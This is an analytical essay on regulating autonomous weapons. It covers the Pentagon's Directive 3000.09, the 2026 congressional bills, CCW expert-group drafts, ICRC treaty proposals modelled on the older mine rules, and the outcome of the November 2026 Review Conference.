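Under the American directive on autonomous weapons, any change to a fielded system must go through further testing, and a variant needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. An army at war may need to update its software every few weeks, so it will want to count few changes as substantial. The directive also requires that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick repairs are useful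 for known faults, but they leave less time to find out what else has changed.

### Who has to approve an American AI weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Pentagon lawyers carry out a preliminary legal review for the first approval and a complete one for the second, and these reviews roughly match the stages in Article 36.

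The exemptions cover many of the weapons that armies have used for years. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks do not need the special approval if they engage only objects, not people. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it either, and the directive excludes mines altogether. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when novel conditions are most likely. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed as enacted in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers notification of waivers under the directive.

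It is hard to tell how well the process works because, as with weapon reviews in general, outsiders cannot tell whether it is strict or goes unused. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The news site Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

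### The directive in 2026

In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

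Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this quickly, but there is a risk that the Pentagon will save time by testing less. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the danger a rapid revision could pose to American and allied troops. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

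Congress may put some of the rules into law, which would make them harder for the Pentagon to relax. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into statute, set criteria for testing, and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record could be the most useful part for reviewers, because they could use it to find conditions that earlier tests had left out. But the bill also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

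The House version would extend the directive to software used in planning missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS similarly argues that software able to select targets and direct weapons at them should count as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs only in a command post. A mistake in such software could affect every weapon it directs, including those whose own sensors work perfectly, so there is a good case for reviewing it. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that only advises a human commander.

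The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's office for operational testing run the tests and ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring unmanned weapons into use quickly and in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

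## Writing limits on AI weapons into rules

Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Limits on other armies need a treaty, or at least a text that most governments accept. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), most recently in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group decides by consensus, so a single party can block a result. Supporters of a treaty often base their arguments on the older rules on mines and gas.

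### Two uses of the mine rules

Docherty made the broadest claim for Human Rights Watch in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, arguing that states have repeatedly banned weapons that nobody controls and should also ban autonomous ones. Docherty's first example is the Hague convention of 1907, which required mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Docherty says this suggests that states thought mines "unacceptably dangerous without human control".

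In 1907, a British proposal for a ban failed, and the delegates agreed only that unanchored mines could stay active for up to an hour after their users lost control of them. Anchored mines could stay active indefinitely. Drones move, as unanchored mines do, so the convention is a good precedent for a time limit on drones but a poor one for banning them.

The Mine Ban Treaty supports Docherty better. It bans anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates on command, so the legality of these mines does depend on human control. But anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, even though vehicles set them off in the same way. Docherty also says that fear of uncontrollable effects largely motivated the bans on chemical and biological weapons. That is easier to defend for biological weapons than for chemical ones, where revulsion against poison explains more of the motivation.

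The ICRC treats the mine rules as a baseline. It says armies used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons until the harm to civilians led states to write special rules. Under the 1996 landmine protocol, several duties that normally govern attacks begin when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. The ICRC reasons by analogy that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so a commander could not postpone the legal judgement until the weapon had found a target.

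The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people. States would limit the types of target that all other autonomous weapons could attack and the duration, scale and area of their operation, and would allow them only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. Where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves.

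Most of these restrictions have a counterpart in the mine rules, but drones differ too much from mines for diplomats to simply copy the old wording.

### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a tank-hunting drone is searching its approved area when the enemy jams its radio. The operator can no longer watch it or call it off, but the software can still choose a target and attack. A rule copied from 1907 would give the drone an hour to become harmless. The table compares how far drones and a mine drifting in a two-knot current could travel in that hour, using round figures for the drones' speeds.

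| Weapon | Speed | Distance in one hour | Area within reach | Time to travel 3.7 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting mine | 3.7 km/h | 3.7 km | 43 km² | 1 hour |
| Small quadcopter | 60 km/h | 60 km | 11,300 km² | 3 min 42 s |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 180 km/h | 180 km | 102,000 km² | 74 s |
| Jet-powered drone | 600 km/h | 600 km | 1.1 million km² | 22 s |

In an hour, the propeller-driven drone could reach any point in an area about the size of South Korea. Many small quadcopters run out of battery sooner, so a one-hour limit would not restrict them.

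A drone also meets more possible victims in an hour than a mine does. Suppose it attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees, passes two of them a minute and finds no tanks. If its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one civilian vehicle within an hour is:

1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%

Within one minute, the chance is about 2%.

It would be better to base the limit on distance:

*If no person can stop the weapon, it must not select a new target. It may complete an attack on a target that a person has already approved. Otherwise it must become harmless before it could leave its approved area.*

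The longest permitted time is then the distance to the edge of the area divided by the drone's speed. A drone flying at 180 km/h, three kilometres from the edge, would have 60 seconds.

Armies would object that, under such a rule, an enemy could disarm every drone still searching for a target by jamming the front. Resistance to jamming is a main reason armies want autonomy. The objection is serious, and negotiators would probably have to concede something, such as a few minutes of further searching over ground where soldiers know there are no civilians. The hour allowed in 1907 was a similar concession to fleeing warships.

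States could also evade the rule by interpreting "control" broadly, since the 1907 convention never defined it. On the last day of the expert group's talks in September 2026, Türkiye put on record that the word should not mean constant, direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that view, a drone hunting without a link is still under control because somebody set its boundaries before launch, so the time limit never starts to run. The draft above does not use the word and applies whenever no person can stop the weapon, so the time limit for a drone that never had a link would run from launch.

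The group's wording was looser. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), recommends that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. A state could meet this recommendation with only an off switch, which would be useless once jamming had cut the link to the weapon. The draft also sets no time limit for deactivation.

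An inspector could test a lost-link rule by cutting the link on a test range and timing the drone's response. But if the timer is only software, the army could change it in every drone the night after the test. A separate hardware timer would be harder to alter, and investigators could look for it in wrecks.

Negotiators would also have to define "harmless". A drone that flies home may lead the enemy to its operators, one that lands armed may kill whoever finds it, and one that blows itself up may do so over a house. Disabling the fuse and then landing would usually be safest for civilians.

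### Where the weapon may operate

The 1996 protocol allows long-lived anti-personnel mines only in fenced and monitored fields. A drone cannot have a fence, but it can have a boundary:

*Users may activate the weapon only inside a boundary that they have recorded, and only where they have good reason to expect no civilians. The weapon must stop attacking if it crosses the boundary or can no longer establish its position.*

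The December 2025 draft similarly recommends limiting these weapons to "a defined perimeter". It sets no maximum size, so an army could draw the perimeter around a province. Negotiators could prevent this by limiting the area to what the users can keep under observation. An army could also order a town to evacuate and then assume that nobody had stayed.

Armies already use most autonomous weapons away from civilians, mostly to defend ships and bases. The rule would largely confirm this practice, which should make it easier to accept. But an army that wants to send drones into a contested town will see the rule as a ban on the use it cares about most.

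Investigators could check compliance by comparing drone strike locations with the recorded boundary, but only if a treaty explicitly required the army to hand over the record.

### What the weapon may attack

The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons "to military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. If somebody launches a drone while soldiers are aboard, the bus may be civilian again before the drone strikes, whereas a tank's status is much less likely to change.

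The December draft recommended restricting the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC takes to mean objects that are military by nature. By July 2026 the restriction was no longer in the text. The ICRC asked for it back, along with its proposed ban on targeting people.

Investigators could check a target clause by showing the camera of a captured, working drone several hundred pictures of buses, tractors and tanks and recording which ones it accepted as targets. They would not need the software's source code, which helps because Türkiye also stated that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. An army could defeat the test by programming its drones to wipe their memory if captured. It could also give a drone a broad target profile and call it narrow, for example by labelling every tracked vehicle "armoured".

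The definition of an autonomous weapon gives armies another way to avoid the limits. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in September that a weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it picks the individual objects, it falls inside. This distinction is sensible, but it does not settle what happens if a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive. An army could claim that the drones were still attacking the group its officers had chosen, and that none of the limits applied.

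### Warning, records and clearance

Warnings are the easiest of the old duties to check, because they are public and carry a date. They are less useful for drones than for mines. A minefield stays in place for months, so ships can learn to avoid it, whereas a drone's area may change every few hours, and announcing it would tell the enemy where to expect an attack. A workable clause might read:

*Users must announce the area and period of operation to civilians before activation. If surprise is essential, they must announce it as soon as the attack is over.*

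An army could call every attack a surprise, much as the 1907 convention let navies delay notice for "military exigencies". It could also publish a warning for an entire region and blame anyone who stayed. The clause should therefore state that a warning does not relieve the attacker of any other duty. The clause would probably work better at sea, where notices to mariners already exist and a zone can last for weeks.

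Records are easier to keep for drones than for mines. A launch crew's equipment could automatically save the software version, target list, boundary and time of every launch. The drone could add an image of whatever it attacked, unless jamming stopped the transmission and the explosion destroyed the memory.

*Users must keep a record of every launch, and of every strike where they receive the data, and must give these records to investigators on request.*

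An army could still alter an embarrassing record. One remedy is for the army to send a digital fingerprint of each file to an outside body on the day of the launch. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the file's contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different code. Investigators could then detect tampering without the army having to disclose its operations while the war continues. The method cannot detect a record that was false from the start, and it does not help if the army refuses to hand over the file.

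The records would also make clearance possible. Suppose an army launches 10,000 drones, and 1,500 of them lose contact without a confirmed explosion. If each could fly another five kilometres after its last known position, the search area for one drone would be 79 square kilometres. Without that position, the search area could be most of the front.

*After the fighting, users must remove or disable every weapon that may remain dangerous, or give its last known position to whoever clears the area.*

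Clearance teams could compare the number of wrecks they find with the number of missing drones. As with naval mines, an army could use a long ceasefire to put off these duties. Requiring the army to hand over the drones' positions once it has left an area would partly solve this problem.

None of the older rules covered a weapon that changes its own behaviour. The December draft recommended that no system be able to alter its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". But in September France said that limits on such changes were among the elements missing from the final report.

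### The two bans the ICRC wants

The ICRC's clause against anti-personnel autonomous weapons covers any system designed or used so as "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words. The ICRC added "or used", which avoids the loophole that "primarily designed" left in the 1996 protocol.

The ICRC argues mainly that software cannot reliably tell who is protected. A fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

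The hardest case for this ban is a fenced border strip that no civilian can enter. The 1996 protocol allows anti-personnel mines there, and a government could reasonably ask why a more discriminating machine should be illegal. The fence protects civilians but not soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender. An army could also try to get around the ban by using a target profile for rifles instead of people. The clause probably covers this, because in practice the weapon would attack whoever held the rifle, but negotiators could make that explicit.

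The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to draft, because every weapon is unpredictable to some extent. The ICRC justifies the ban by comparing the use of such weapons to blind firing. Its proposed wording prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Unless the treaty defines "sufficiently", each state will decide for itself how much unpredictability is acceptable.

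### How the experts worded predictability and control

The December draft prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Another paragraph recommends that the people responsible for a weapon be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately". Suppose an army knows that its drone hits the wrong target in 1% of attacks but cannot predict which ones. The army could claim to have anticipated the effects statistically. The ICRC might answer that the user must be able to predict more than an average, and the draft does not settle which is right.

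Human Rights Watch complained in January that negotiators had deleted stricter language requiring effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2026). The July draft restored these four requirements, and the ICRC welcomed the change in its working paper. Some delegations then objected that the terms had no agreed legal meaning. One delegation replied in September that a system only has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, according to a United Nations transcript.

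In den Bosch tried to find a compromise. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, he explains that he had clarified the disputed terms. He had also changed another requirement because understanding "is difficult to ensure". The December draft recommended ensuring that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but the September version required only that these could be understood. An army might therefore satisfy the new version with a good manual, even if no operator had read it.

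A numerical rule would be easier to check. States could agree on a maximum rate of wrong strikes and allow a weapon only in conditions where tests had shown it stayed below that rate. Outside those conditions, it would have to stop its attack. The 1996 landmine protocol did something similar for self-destruct devices. But a drone's errors depend far more on its surroundings than a timer's do, so states would also have to agree on the tests. Otherwise, an army could choose easy ones.

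The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records several complaints about the result. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control, but the United States praised the paragraphs on control as a critical advance.

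### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia told the same meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. It also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

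The United States agrees that existing law is sufficient and prefers voluntary norms. In March, American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September they had accepted a text that refers to both control and human judgement. They asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and for states to exchange information about their practice.

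Other governments have narrower concerns. India does not want rules that stigmatise new technology or slow legitimate research. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that the word "must" in the report reflects only duties that a state already has. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

These states have a point about much of the negotiating text. A ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot limit "as required by IHL" adds nothing to Article 51(4) for a state already bound by it. The ICRC makes nearly the same criticism, since it wants clauses that do more than "merely restate" the law.

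But existing law sets no time limit for a drone that has lost its link, no maximum search area and no duty to record strikes. States that accept the general rule can also reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A drone that confuses tractors with tanks might pass the American manual's test and fail the ICRC's if the army expected to use it near farms. The other common argument for new rules is that the law places duties on states and people but not on machines, which some governments think leaves gaps in accountability. In den Bosch summarised it this way to Reuters in a March report carried by ThePrint. This argument is less persuasive because a person always launches the weapon, and the law can hold that person responsible.

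### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew while the experts were still working. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide on a new mandate. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

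On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, in which every UN member has a seat, passed a resolution urging CCW states to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The resolution is not binding, and "instrument" could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines, so the vote overstates support for a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better measure, although JURIST describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

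The conference ended on 21 November, a day late, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention has 128 parties, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented consensus. Instead, the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the group will make a recommendation on that.

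The new mandate keeps Schialer's two-year timeline but not his proposed protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down. The Swiss view has some merit, because the previous mandate asked the experts only for "elements of an instrument", while the new one requires them to draft the instrument itself. But the CCW has not produced a protocol since 2003, and the states that blocked a treaty mandate this time can block a binding text in 2028.

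States may be able to combine a treaty with guidelines. Switzerland has said it could accept a mix of binding and political commitments. For example, a protocol might ban weapons from selecting new targets without a link, while guidelines that experts can update cover test methods and record formats. But if the binding part only restated existing duties, the limits on a drone that lost its link would be no clearer than they are now.
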